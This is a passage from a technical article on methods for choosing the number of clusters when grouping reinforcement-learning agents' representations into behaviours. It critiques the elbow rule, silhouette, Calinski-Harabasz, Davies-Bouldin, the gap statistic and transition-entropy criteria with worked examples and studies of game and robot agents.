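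They then deliberately chose wrong values of K. With 7 clusters, digits that look alike shared a cluster: 4 with 9, 5 with 8, and 0 with 6. With 20, some digits split into several clusters by tilt or roundness. For example, upright and slanted 1s separated, as did two styles of 2 and two styles of 6.

Kilinc and Uysal show example images for these two settings but give no scores. We can calculate scores for idealized versions, assuming equal numbers of each digit. Seven clusters, made up of three merged pairs of digits and four intact digits, would have a homogeneity of 0.82, a completeness of 1 and a V of 0.90. If twenty clusters split every digit in half, homogeneity would be 1, completeness 0.77 and V 0.87.

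Completeness is lower because the twenty clusters separate upright 1s from slanted ones, even though these are as easy to tell apart as the three stages of tunnel-digging in Breakout. Splitting the 1s arbitrarily, with no visible difference between the halves, would give exactly the same score. Low completeness is therefore a reason to inspect the clusters, but it doesn't prove that K is too large.

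The images also have structure that the digit labels don't describe. When Kilinc and Uysal trained the network to recognise scaling or shearing instead of rotation, its representations still formed some groups, but these didn't correspond to digits. Such groups would score badly against the digit labels even if they captured something else about the handwriting.

### The labels have a granularity too

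Almost everyone would agree that digits should have ten labels, but the number of labels for an agent's behaviours is up to whoever writes them. If three people labelled the 80 states in the halved clustering, which has eight clusters of 10, one might distinguish all eight halves, another the original four behaviours, and the third two broad groups of those behaviours. The same clustering would get a V of 1 with the eight labels, 0.8 with the four and 0.5 with the two. Choosing K to maximise V would therefore mostly recover the number of labels that somebody had already chosen.

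Rosenberg and Hirschberg's experiments show how much V depends on the labels. They clustered 1,884 news documents that people had sorted into 12 topics, and V peaked at 35 clusters. Part of the reason may be that a topic such as "Elections" covers several separate stories, each with its own vocabulary. Another topic was "Miscellaneous", which no algorithm should be expected to find as a single group. In another experiment, they clustered spoken words by pitch accent, the way a speaker makes a word stand out. They first merged certain variants of each accent into one label, which was sensible but also determined how fine the labels were. V was still rising at around 30 clusters, and they argued that a large K isn't a fault in itself if homogeneity improves while completeness holds steady. Jerdee and colleagues would presumably want to correct for chance before accepting that argument.

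Recordings of play come without labels, and each way of adding them has a weakness. Code can label states from game variables, but we can't tell from a low oxygen level whether the submarine is heading for the surface or still chasing a diver. People can label video clips, but they may disagree about how many behaviours they see, as readers of the Ninja list could. If the labels come from descriptions written after looking at the clusters, as in the Jumper comparison, the clusters have already influenced the labels, so a high score means little.

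Labelling a sample of states twice before clustering, once coarsely and once finely, reduces dependence on a single level of detail. Every fine label must fall inside one coarse label. Jerdee and colleagues illustrate such a pair with towns and countries, where knowing the town identifies the country but not the reverse. A clustering that lies between the two levels has a homogeneity of 1 against the coarse labels and a completeness of 1 against the fine ones. It fails the coarse check if it mixes behaviours that even a casual viewer would separate, and the fine check if it splits behaviours that even a careful viewer would leave whole. Several values of K may pass both checks, and the scores then give no reason to prefer one of them.

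## Can standard cluster-quality scores choose the number?

Recordings of play rarely come with behaviour labels, so homogeneity and completeness can't be computed for most agents. Other scores use only the points and their clusters, and improve when clusters are tighter, farther apart, or both. Researchers usually cluster the data at every K from 2 to perhaps 20 and keep the K with the best score.

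### The elbow

The best-known rule is to plot the k-means total $J(K)$ against K and look for the elbow, where a steep fall turns into a gentle one. Adding a centre should reduce the total a lot when it separates real groups, and only a little when it splits a real group. For the six points from the first section, the totals for K = 1, 2 and 3 were 154, 4 and 2.5, so the elbow is at K = 2, which is the correct number. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call the rule statistical folklore.

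Unfortunately, the curve also bends when there are no groups. Spread a large number of points evenly along a line of length $L$. Their mean squared distance from the middle is $L^2/12$. The best K centres cut the line into K equal segments of length $L/K$, so

$$\frac{J(K)}{J(1)}=\frac{(L/K)^2/12}{L^2/12}=\frac{1}{K^2}.$$

That leaves 25% of the original total at K = 2, 11% at K = 3 and 6% at K = 4. The second centre removes 75 percentage points, the third 14 and the fourth 5. Most people would see an elbow at 2 or 3, even though the data contain no boundaries.

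Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that researchers should abandon the rule and that reviewers should reject conclusions based on it. The two axes of the plot have different units, so the angle between two parts of the curve has no meaning, and stretching an axis can move the apparent bend. Several programs try to find the elbow by formula, but they have the same problem. Multiplying all the data by 10 leaves the clusters unchanged but makes the totals 100 times larger, and most of the geometric formulas can then pick a different K. Testing more values of K can also change the answer. On a data set with three overlapping clusters, one such program, AutoElbow, chose 3 when Schubert tested values of K up to 10, and 6 when he tested values up to 25.

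He adds that a usable method should subtract the fall that occurs even in random data, and should be able to return one cluster when the data has no cluster structure. His own baseline for points on a line, $1/K$, is wrong because he adds the variances of the segments instead of averaging them, though $1/K$ is about right for points spread over a square. Schubert traces the elbow rule to Robert Thorndike, who also had doubts about it and wrote in 1953 that his curves gave little support for the number he had expected.

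### Scores that compare tightness with separation

The silhouette looks at each point in turn. Let $a_i$ be the mean distance from point $i$ to the other members of its cluster, and $b_i$ the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)} .$$

A value near 1 means the point sits well inside its own cluster, 0 means it lies on a border, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster. The score for a clustering is the average over all points, and we choose the K with the highest average.

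The Calinski–Harabasz score, also called the variance ratio criterion, starts from the k-means totals:

$$CH(K)=\frac{\big(J(1)-J(K)\big)/(K-1)}{J(K)/(n-K)} .$$

The numerator is the reduction in scatter from clustering, divided by $K-1$, the number of clusters beyond the first. The denominator is the remaining scatter, adjusted for the number of points. Higher scores are better, and dividing by $K-1$ is meant to keep the score from rising just because $K$ increases.

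The Davies–Bouldin score works with whole clusters. Let $S_i$ be the average distance of cluster $i$'s members from their centre, and $M_{ij}$ the distance between the centres of clusters $i$ and $j$:

$$DB(K)=\frac1K\sum_i\ \max_{j\neq i}\ \frac{S_i+S_j}{M_{ij}} .$$

For each cluster, the formula uses the neighbour that is hardest to tell apart from it, so a lower score is better. K needs a sensible upper limit, because when every point has its own cluster, all the $S_i$ are zero and the score is 0, the best possible value.

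We can try all three scores on the eight points used earlier to show mixing and fragmentation, which are at 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 11. The middle four points belong to one behaviour, and each outer pair belongs to a different behaviour.

| K | Lowest total | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz | Davies–Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 0.43 | 12.7 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | **0.68** | 41.7 | **0.30** |
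| 4 | 2 | 0.61 | **69.3** | 0.38 |

The silhouette and Davies–Bouldin scores are best at 3 clusters, the number of behaviours. The Calinski–Harabasz score is best at 4, where the middle behaviour is split in half. This is because the halves are much tighter than the whole, and the score doesn't measure how close together they are.

The evenly filled line shows what each formula prefers when the data offer no guidance:

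| K | Share of J(1) left | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz | Davies–Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.63 | 3(n − 2) | 0.5 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.59 | 4(n − 3) | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.57 | 5(n − 4) | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.54 | 11(n − 10) | 0.5 |

The silhouette score is highest at the smallest $K$ tested. Points near the two ends of the line score well because they have a neighbouring cluster on only one side, and they make up a larger share of the data when there are few segments. The Calinski–Harabasz score rises with $K$ until there are about half as many clusters as points, because substituting $J(K)=J(1)/K^2$ into its formula gives $(K+1)(n-K)$. The Davies–Bouldin score is ½ for every $K$, because a segment's members lie on average a quarter of its length from its centre and neighbouring centres are one segment length apart.

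Someone who computed only the silhouette would report two clusters, with a fairly good score of 0.63. None of these three scores can show that there is just one cluster, because each can be computed only for two or more.

### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the total with what one would get from data without clusters. The usual reference is a set of points scattered uniformly over a box that spans the real data. We generate $B$ such sets, cluster each of them at every K, and write $J_b(K)$ for the total in set $b$. The gap is

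$$\text{Gap}(K)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log J_b(K)-\log J(K).$$

A large gap means that the real clusters are much tighter than clusters in structureless data. The stopping rule is to take the smallest K for which

$$\text{Gap}(K)\ \ge\ \text{Gap}(K+1)-s_{K+1},\qquad s_K=\sqrt{1+1/B}\ \,\text{sd}_K ,$$

where $\text{sd}_K$ is the standard deviation of the $B$ reference values of $\log J_b(K)$. In words, we stop as soon as one more cluster fails to improve the gap by more than the noise in the simulation. K = 1 is a possible answer. On the evenly filled line, the real total and the reference total fall by the same factor at each step, so the gap stays around zero and the rule should stop at 1. The elbow and the three scores above can't do that.

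The rule can also stop at 1 when it shouldn't. For example, points spread evenly over three short stretches of a line, from 0 to 1, from 5 to 6 and from 10 to 11, form three obvious clusters. For a large sample, the gap at K = 1, 2, 3 and 4 is −0.51, −0.52, 2.60 and 2.31. The gap peaks at the correct number, 3, but the rule stops at 1 because two centres fit three clusters poorly, which makes the gap fall slightly between K = 1 and K = 2.

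In simulations in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025), the gap statistic often underestimated the number of clusters, and sometimes gave 1 even when the clusters were well separated. Choosing the K with the largest gap instead would give 3 here. But *Semiparametric Elliptical Mixture Clustering for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) warns that in high dimensions the gap may keep growing as the algorithm adds small artificial clusters, and therefore prefers the stopping rule.

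The rule used to read a number off the gap statistic's curve can change the result. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the manual page for the method in the widely used statistics program R, lists five such rules and includes a made-up curve for comparing them. On that curve, the rules give 3, 5 or 6 clusters. R's default rule differs from the 2001 rule, and by default R adds up plain distances where the original used squared ones. Writing only "We chose K with the gap statistic" therefore leaves out information that a reader would need to get the same K.

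### How the scores did on toy data

Schubert ran these scores and eight elbow formulas on five small data sets. On a set with three well-separated clusters, all eight elbow formulas gave 3. On a set with 25 blobs, some of which touch, the formulas' answers ranged from 3 to 38. Calinski–Harabasz gave 25, while silhouette and Davies–Bouldin gave 21 because they counted touching blobs as one. Researchers who clustered the internal states of walking robots also found that silhouette favours fewer, larger clusters.

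On uniformly scattered points, silhouette and Davies–Bouldin gave 4 clusters. Calinski–Harabasz gave 9 when K could go up to 10 and 20 when K could go up to 25, so its answer depended mostly on the range Schubert allowed. The gap statistic correctly gave 1 for a single bell-shaped cloud but did not identify the uniform data as unclustered, which is odd because it uses uniform data as its reference. Schubert prints the statistic's stopping rule with K − 1 instead of K + 1. This is probably a misprint, but it makes it hard to know what his program did.

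He recommends Calinski–Harabasz, the gap statistic or BIC, which penalizes a model for each cluster it adds. He also advises users to look at the whole plot of scores, not just its maximum, because uniform data produce no clear peak. Five tidy data sets are weak evidence for ranking the better scores against each other, but they are enough to reject the elbow method, which reported clusters in both of the sets that had none.

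Even the best case in Schubert's test, the blob data, had two defensible answers, 8 clusters and 25. Going from 7 to 8 gave the largest improvement over the expected total, because it separated a distant group and improved the clustering in the centre. Going from 24 to 25 only resolved three overlapping blobs. Schubert considers both results useful and concludes that no clustering is optimal independently of what a user finds interesting.

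### Why agent data are harder

A game-playing agent's situation changes gradually. While the agent walks along a ledge, each frame differs only a little from the one before, and so, usually, does the frame's representation. The representations from a recorded episode therefore form something closer to a continuous path than to separate blobs. Some paths have real breaks, for example when a new level begins, but the stretches between breaks resemble the evenly filled line. On those stretches, silhouette will tend to peak at few clusters and Calinski–Harabasz at many, whatever the agent has learned.

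The gap statistic loses its advantage here because its reference data fill a box evenly, while the states lie along a thread. For a thread that winds across a two-dimensional map, the total falls like $1/K^2$, as on the line, once the K pieces are short enough to be nearly straight. For the filled box, it falls only like $1/K$. The gap therefore grows like $2\log K-\log K=\log K$, so each doubling of the number of clusters raises it by about 0.7. It stops growing only when the pieces are about as short as the thread is thick. A large gap then shows only that the states don't fill the map evenly, which we already knew, and not that they fall into groups. A fairer reference would be artificial trajectories that drift as smoothly as the real ones but have no distinct behaviours.

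Common situations also outweigh rare ones. By the formula for merging clusters in Ward's method, separating a behaviour that makes up a share $p$ of the states, at distance $d$ from the rest, lowers the mean squared distance by $p(1-p)d^2$. At the same distance, this reduction is about 25 times smaller for a behaviour that fills 1% of the recording than for one that fills half. Suppose the other 99% of states lie evenly along a line of length $L$ and the rare behaviour lies off to one side. With two clusters, k-means cuts the common behaviour in half instead of separating the rare one, unless the rare one is at least 2.5$L$ away. In Ninja, the rare behaviour could be touching the mushroom, which is the goal of the level. If k-means never produces a clustering that isolates this behaviour, no score can select one.

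The gap statistic can also undercount clusters when their sizes are uneven. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, divided 1,530 points between two round clouds five standard deviations apart and varied the clouds' relative sizes. The gap statistic gave the correct count of two when the clouds were equal or when one was two or four times as large as the other. When one was eight or sixteen times as large, it gave a count of one.

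Every score above is computed from distances, but when points vary independently in many dimensions, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away. For points that fill a $d$-dimensional box, using $K$ clusters reduces the total squared distance to cluster centres to roughly $K^{-2/d}$ of its one-cluster value. Doubling the number of clusters therefore halves the total when $d=2$, but reduces it by only about 0.3% when $d=512$, the size of the DQN's last hidden layer. Real representations don't fill all of their dimensions, so the effect is weaker in practice, but nobody knows the right $d$ in advance.

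Mohajer and colleagues tested the gap statistic on two clusters of 50 points, one spread through a box and the other along a line. With two features, it found both clusters. With 100 features, the gap rose at every step, so the stopping rule never applied. This happened because the distances were nearly equal, which made the real total $J$ and the reference total fall by the same amount at each step, keeping a constant difference $D$ between them. The gap is then $\log\big((J+D)/J\big)$, which grows as $J$ shrinks. They proposed dropping the logarithm, so that the gap is $D$ and the rule stops at 2. But this version handled uneven sizes even less well, failing once one cloud was about twice as large as the other, and it did worse on overlapping clusters. An agent's recording is likely to combine many dimensions, uneven cluster sizes and overlap.

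Compressing the representations to two dimensions first avoids the loss of contrast, but the scores then measure how well the points cluster in the two-dimensional map. In a t-SNE plot, the visible groups change with the random seed, so a high silhouette score may reflect the projection rather than clusters in the original representations.

Finally, even if the clusters were perfectly separated, a score could show only that two groups of representations lie far apart, not whether the difference between them matters to anyone. Some evidence suggests that distance in a trained agent reflects more than the picture on the screen. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the frames in a cluster were from the cluster's average frame, pixel by pixel. In Ninja the mean distance was 88 for an untrained agent and 142 for a trained one, so training had brought together states that look less alike. However,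 a trained agent also gets further into the level and sees more varied scenery, which would raise the distance by itself. The result is encouraging for clustering in general, but it gives no reason to expect that the K with the best separation also has the clearest meanings, and in Jumper separation was no guide to meaning.

### Scores on real agents

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) applied three of the scores to five agents trained on CoinRun, a Procgen game similar to Ninja. Some of the agents received a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The DQN agent received no bonus and explored least. It had the lowest silhouette of the five (0.28, against 0.46 for the best curious agent) and the worst Davies–Bouldin score (1.46, against 0.83). Yet Pandev reports that it had a high Calinski–Harabasz score, and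 suggests that its representations were narrow and overfitted, so they were compact but not rich in meaning.

The explanation fits the formula, which rewards compactness wherever it comes from. An agent that keeps seeing the same few scenes may produce a few tight bunches of points. But the evidence is weak. Pandev gives neither the Calinski–Harabasz values nor the number of clusters. The scores also don't describe the agents' own activations. They come from a separate network, a variational autoencoder, which learned to compress each agent's screen images to 32 numbers and reconstruct them. A DQN that hardly explored would give that network a narrow set of images to compress, whatever was going on inside the DQN. What the study does show is that scores for the same agent can point in different directions, so a researcher who reports only one of them can choose a flattering one. (Incidentally,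 the evenly filled line beats all five agents on silhouette, though scores from one dimension and from 32 aren't really comparable.)

Zhang and colleagues used the same three scores to compare ways of reducing representations to two dimensions. They took the clusters from their codebook, projected the same states with UMAP, t-SNE and three older methods, and computed the scores on each map. They averaged the results over three games and three training runs per game. Their own map scored best on all three measures, and its Calinski–Harabasz value was about ten times that of any other map.

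The codebook's win is unsurprising. It forms its clusters on the same map where they are scored, so each cluster occupies a separate region. Training had also placed the codebook's entries to reduce the squared distances used to calculate Calinski–Harabasz. The other methods had to display clusters formed elsewhere, which can look less compact on their maps even if the maps are no worse.

The comparison does show that the usual projections scatter these particular clusters, which matters to anyone who wants to view them in t-SNE. Showing that the new map reveals better clusters would require clustering afresh on each map and comparing the results with behaviour labels, or at least computing the scores in the original high-dimensional space. The comparison also gives no evidence about which K to use. Zhang and colleagues had three scores available but didn't use them to choose K.

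### How recent papers use the elbow

Researchers still use the elbow on agents despite Schubert's advice, but how much harm this does depends on what the clusters are for. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) describe a method that replaces an agent's policy with a short list of rules. To collect training data for the rules, they let the agent act and record the states it visits, such as the position and speed of a car. The agent passes through some regions far more often than others, so rules trained on these states alone would fit those regions best and the rest poorly. The researchers therefore group the states with k-means, set K by the elbow, pick cluster centres with equal probability, and add a little noise. They then run the policy on each resulting state to get its action.

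The elbow is good enough for choosing K here. Nobody reads or names these clusters, so if K is 30 when 40 would have been better, the sample just covers the states a little less evenly. The researchers can also measure any harm this does, since they test how closely the finished rules match the agent's actions and how well the rules perform the task.

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use the elbow to help explain an agent that adjusts the angle of mobile-phone antennas. Their system answers questions such as "When will you uptilt?" It first replaces each measurement with a level, such as low or high, and gathers the states in which the agent took the action in question. K-means then groups those states, with K set by the elbow and, in one comparison, capped at 40. The system turns each cluster into one condition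 in the answer and joins the conditions with "or".

Here K affects what the reader learns. In the basic procedure, a measurement enters a condition only if it has the same level in all of the cluster's frequent states. If K is too small, a cluster mixes situations with different levels, and the condition becomes vague or loses the measurement. If K is too large, the answer becomes a long list of conditions that differ only in minor details. The same two failures occur in Jumper, but here they appear in finished sentences that a telecom engineer might act on.

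Terra and colleagues used the elbow method to choose K while varying several other settings. When they raised the number of levels per measurement from two to six, the average number of conditions grew from about 15 to 21, and the match between the explanations and the agent's actions improved from 59 to 75 on a scale of 100. The finer levels and the additional clusters may each account for part of that gain, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Terra and colleagues already turn each explanation into rules and test how well those rules predict the agent's actions, so they could hold the number of levels constant, try K = 5, 10, 20 and 40, and compare each gain in accuracy with the extra reading it requires.

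## Can the order of the agent's behaviour choose the number?

The silhouette and the other scores in the previous section depend only on distances, so shuffling the frames of a recording would not change them. But an agent's behaviours tend to follow one another in a regular order, such as running up, jumping and landing. If each cluster matches one such behaviour, the current cluster should be a good predictor of the next one. Researchers can therefore compare values of K without labels, by measuring how well each cluster predicts the next.

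### Ten phases of a gallop

Running is a good test case for this because biomechanics already divides a stride into phases that repeat in a fixed order, such as stance (foot on the ground) and swing (foot in the air). *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) analyses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional robot that runs on one front leg and one back leg. At each step, its policy reads 17 numbers (the height and tilt of the body, the angles of the joints and various speeds) and outputs six torques, one per joint.

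The researchers recorded five runs of 1,000 steps, placed the 5,000 states on a plane with UMAP, and built a tree of clusters with Ward's rule. They then cut the tree at every K from 2 to 20 and counted the moves between clusters. Write $N_i$ for the number of steps in cluster $i$, $N$ for the total, and $P_{ij}$ for the share of steps in cluster $i$ after which the robot is in cluster $j$. Their criterion is

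$$H_c(K)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{N_i}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_2 P_{ij}.$$

$H_c$ is a conditional entropy, like the one used to calculate homogeneity, but it measures the uncertainty about the next cluster when we know the current one. It was lowest at K = 10, where the published counts give about 0.61 bits. It would be 3.3 bits if all ten clusters were equally likely to come next.

Nine of the ten clusters each led to one particular cluster more than 70% of the time. The exception was cluster 5, which led to cluster 0 in 276 cases and to cluster 6 in 244. The robot therefore has two cycles, a short one through clusters 0 to 5 and a long one through all ten. In the short cycle it is in the air (0), lands on its front leg (1), pulls in the rear leg (2 and 3), leans back (4) and takes off again (5). In the long cycle it leans further back after take-off, lands on the rear leg or both legs,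 and has to jump again. Yasui and colleagues suggest that the robot enters the long cycle when it fails to get from cluster 5 back to cluster 0.

To find out what determines which of the two cycles the robot follows, they fitted a simple model to its actions in cluster 5, once for the steps that led to cluster 0 and once for those that led to cluster 6. The body's tilting speed influenced the torques noticeably more before the detour. They argue that an average over the whole run would have hidden this, because tilting speed matters little in the other phases. This is a good reason to choose a clustering fine enough to isolate the moment of the split.

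It also suggests that cluster 5 is a mixed cluster. The trained policy always applies the same torques in the same state, and the simulator adds no randomness during a run, so each complete state has only one possible successor. All 0.61 bits of uncertainty therefore come from grouping the states. One more cluster might have separated the take-offs that lead to cluster 0 from those that lead to cluster 6, but, as with Ninja's cluster 2, the extra border could have fallen elsewhere.

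K = 10 may mostly reflect how many frames the simulator produces per stride. The robot landed on its front leg about 620 times in 5,000 steps, so a stride takes about eight steps. It changed cluster after 95% of steps, although Yasui and colleagues describe their method as encouraging consecutive states to share a cluster. Each cluster is thus close to a single frame of the stride. Anyone with the recording could test the effect of frame rate by dropping every second frame. If K fell to about half, it would depend on the frame rate as much as on the gait.

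The 17 numbers are also the policy's input rather than activations inside its network, so a hand-written controller that made the robot run the same way would produce the same ten clusters. The result describes the gallop well, but clustering hidden-layer activations would test more directly whether the policy represents these phases internally.

### Why long stays look predictable

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, report that the same method failed to give consistent phases for two other simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. They trace part of the problem to self-transitions, which are steps where the agent stays in the same cluster. $H_c$ counts these as successful predictions. If a robot spends a hundred steps in one large cluster, predicting that it will stay there is nearly always correct, however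 many different movements the cluster contains.

Their replacement, external concentration, gives credit only for moves to another cluster:

$$C_{\text{ext}}(K)=\sum_i w_i\,(1-P_{ii})\,\max_{j\ne i}P_{ij}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of all steps in cluster $i$. The factor $1-P_{ii}$ is the probability of leaving the cluster, and the last factor is the probability of the most common move out of it. Higher is better. Two invented clusterings show how far the criteria can disagree:

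| Clustering | $H_c$ (lower is better) | $C_{\text{ext}}$ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, each left on 1% of steps | 0.08 bits | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| A cycle with a move at every step: 90% to the usual successor, 10% to one alternative | 0.47 bits | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |

The two clusters score better on $H_c$, although they show only that the agent will probably stay where it is. The cycle scores 9,000 times as high on $C_{\text{ext}}$, partly because the formula lowers the score twice when departures are rare. $P_{ij}$ is a share of all steps, so it is already small when the agent rarely leaves, and multiplying by $1-P_{ii}$ shrinks it again. If $P_{ij}$ were a share of departures instead, the two clusters would score 0.01.

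$C_{\text{ext}}$ can't choose K by its maximum, because it reaches 1 when every state has its own cluster and hence a single successor. Yasui and colleagues therefore add an elbow rule. They rescale both $C_{\text{ext}}$ and K to run from 0 to 1 over the range they test, which gives $\tilde C$ and $\tilde K$, and choose

$$K^*=\arg\max_{2\le K\le 20}\big[\tilde C(K)-\tilde K\big].$$

An extra cluster has to raise the rescaled score by more than it raises the rescaled K. As with other elbow rules, the answer depends on the range of K. If $C_{\text{ext}}$ followed the smooth curve $1-1/K$, which has no special point, the rule would give $K=6$ with an upper limit of 20 and $K=9$ with an upper limit of 40.

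They also changed the data they cluster. Each point now combines the state and action at one step with the state and action at the next, because two postures may look alike and still need different actions. Since the policy is deterministic, the action contains no information that the state lacks, but including it moves states apart on the map when the robot responds to them differently.

### The results for three robots

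Yasui and colleagues compared the old method with the new one on each robot and averaged over ten random seeds:

| Robot | K, old | K, new | Silhouette, old | Silhouette, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.0 ± 0.0 | 10.3 ± 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.422 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.0 ± 1.8 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.693 |
| Walker2D | 6.3 ± 0.9 | 12.3 ± 5.3 | 0.543 | 0.493 |

K rose considerably for Ant and Walker2D, and silhouette fell for both. For HalfCheetah, K and silhouette changed little. The researchers attribute the fall in silhouette to its bias towards coarse partitions. Cutting a continuous path into shorter pieces brings each piece closer to its neighbours, whether or not the pieces are real phases. The evenly filled line in the previous section behaved the same way.

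The old method averaged 8.0 clusters for HalfCheetah, so the ten in the earlier study were one draw from a range of answers. Both averages are close to the eight frames in a stride, as we would expect if the criteria mostly count frames. (This assumes that the robot ran at the same pace in both studies.)

The spread for Walker2D is a bigger concern, because a standard deviation of 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 20 means the method hardly narrows down the number. The formula suggests a possible reason. If a movement takes 100 equally spaced steps and is divided into K equal clusters, the robot leaves its cluster with probability K/100 and always for the same successor, so $C_{\text{ext}}=(K/100)^2$. This curve gets steeper as K grows and has no elbow. The rule scores K = 2 and K = 20 equally and every number between them lower, so a little noise decides the result. Walker2D had the most self-transitions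 of the three robots, so it is the most like this example.

The flaw in $H_c$ can't fully explain the old method's choices either. On the 100-step loop, $H_c$ would be lowest at K = 2, where the stays are longest. But the old method chose six clusters for Ant with all ten seeds, so something in Ant's maps must have worked against the coarsest clustering.

Yasui and colleagues also made the two changes separately. Besides $C_{\text{ext}}$, they measured rotation, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when moves between clusters circle the centre of the map in one direction, as a repeating gait should:

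| Clustered data and rule for K | Ant, rotation | Ant, $C_{\text{ext}}$ | HalfCheetah, rotation | HalfCheetah, $C_{\text{ext}}$ | Walker2D, rotation | Walker2D, $C_{\text{ext}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only, $H_c$ (old) | 0.371 | 0.174 | 0.614 | 0.775 | 0.403 | 0.007 |
| State only, $C_{\text{ext}}$ | 0.390 | 0.244 | 0.613 | 0.776 | 0.352 | 0.018 |
| Extended data, $H_c$ | 0.645 | 0.298 | 0.762 | 0.834 | 0.464 | 0.008 |
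| Extended data, $C_{\text{ext}}$ (new) | 0.670 | 0.462 | 0.756 | 0.846 | 0.476 | 0.023 |

The new method has the highest $C_{\text{ext}}$ for every robot, but it also uses $C_{\text{ext}}$ to choose K. A high score is therefore to be expected, and the improvement doesn't show that the new clusters are better phases. Rotation is a fairer test because neither rule selects for it. Switching from $H_c$ to $C_{\text{ext}}$ changed rotation by at most 0.05, up in some cases and down in others, while the standard deviation between seeds was between 0.15 and 0.31, so the rotation results give no evidence that the new rule chooses a better K.

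The extended data raised rotation by 0.27 for Ant and 0.15 for HalfCheetah when the rule stayed the same. They also raised $C_{\text{ext}}$, but some of that gain is built in, because each point now contains the next state and action. Points in the same cluster therefore have similar futures, which should make the next cluster easier to predict.

For Walker2D, even the new score is only 0.023. If every departure from a cluster led to the same successor, the agent would leave its cluster on about 15% of steps, staying for six or seven steps at a time. The main cycle had more than twice as many phases as under the old method. Yasui and colleagues interpret these as finer detail in the movement of one leg, which pulls in, kicks out and lands while the other drags along almost like a rod. Their evidence is rendered frames and their own reading of them, so other viewers might consider some neighbouring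 phases the same.

### When a long stay is a good sign

Zhang and colleagues, who trained the codebook agents, also measured how often an agent changes cluster, but they took a low rate as a good sign. They compared 50,000 states from each trained agent with 50,000 from an untrained one. Besides Jumper and Ninja, they used FruitBot, a scrolling game in which the agent steers left or right to collect fruit and pass through gaps in walls.

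| Game | Chance of changing cluster, untrained | Trained | Average stay in steps, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper | 0.58 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| FruitBot | 0.28 | 0.11 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Ninja | 0.27 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

In their reading, a trained agent changes cluster mainly when the scene requires a new behaviour, while an untrained one switches often. $C_{\text{ext}}$ could still score the untrained Jumper agent higher than the trained one. If all clusters had the same chance of being left, the highest possible $C_{\text{ext}}$ would be 0.58², or 0.34, for the untrained agent and 0.22², or 0.05, for the trained one. The untrained agent's moves between clusters are probably too scattered to reach 0.34, but the trained agent couldn't exceed 0.05 however regular its behaviour was.

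The two studies disagree because their behaviours last for different lengths of time. A gait phase may last a single step, so a long stay in one cluster suggests that several phases share it. A skill such as walking along a ledge lasts many steps, so a clustering that captures it has to keep the agent in the same cluster until the agent jumps.

Suppose the walk takes 12 steps. As one cluster, it has a 1/12 chance of ending at each step, and its $C_{\text{ext}}$ score is about 0.007. The score rises to 0.06 if the walk is cut into three pieces of four steps, and to 1 if it is cut into twelve single steps. But nobody could tell the seventh step along a ledge from the eighth, so $C_{\text{ext}}$ would reward the kind of fragmentation that made Jumper's clusters hard to describe. $H_c$ is 0.41 bits for the whole walk, 0.81 for three pieces and 0 for twelve, so choosing the lowest value would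 also select the single steps if the range of K allows them.

Rare switching isn't good evidence that the clusters are meaningful either. An agent stuck against a wall never changes cluster, and with K = 1 no agent ever does. In Ninja, training left the switching rate almost unchanged, yet most of the eight clusters had clear descriptions. Some of the fall in switching rate in Jumper and FruitBot may just reflect where the trained agents went, as with the pixel distances in Ninja.

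We could ignore the length of stays and measure only how predictable the agent's next cluster is when it leaves the current one. This measure gives the same score whether walking is one cluster or twelve, so it no longer rewards fragmentation, but it doesn't penalise it either. It also gives a perfect score to any clustering with K = 2, because the agent can only move to the one other cluster. A researcher still has to decide roughly how long a behaviour should last before the order of clusters can help to choose K. Researchers can get some guidance from biomechanics when the behaviour is a gait. Yasui and colleagues leave tasks without a repeating cycle, which include most games, to future work.

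The expanded version of *Graying the black box* had already used both kinds of evidence in 2016. Two of its four scores favoured clusterings in which the agent rarely moved between clusters and the next cluster was predictable. Rewarding long stays in a cluster made sense for Atari skills that last many frames.

### Methods that fix something other than K

Several earlier methods also describe an agent as a graph, with groups of states as nodes and the moves between them as arrows. The user doesn't have to choose K, but each method has another setting that largely determines the number of groups.

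Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start with one group for each action and keep dividing. Their method needs states made of yes-or-no features, such as "the agent has item 3". For each feature $f$ in a group, it compares the policy's average value estimate when the feature is absent, $q_0$, with the average when it is present, $q_1$:

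$$I_f=|q_0-q_1|\sqrt{p_0\,p_1},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the group's states without and with the feature. The algorithm splits the group that has the most important feature along that feature, and stops when no importance anywhere exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. The number of groups is whatever exists at that point.

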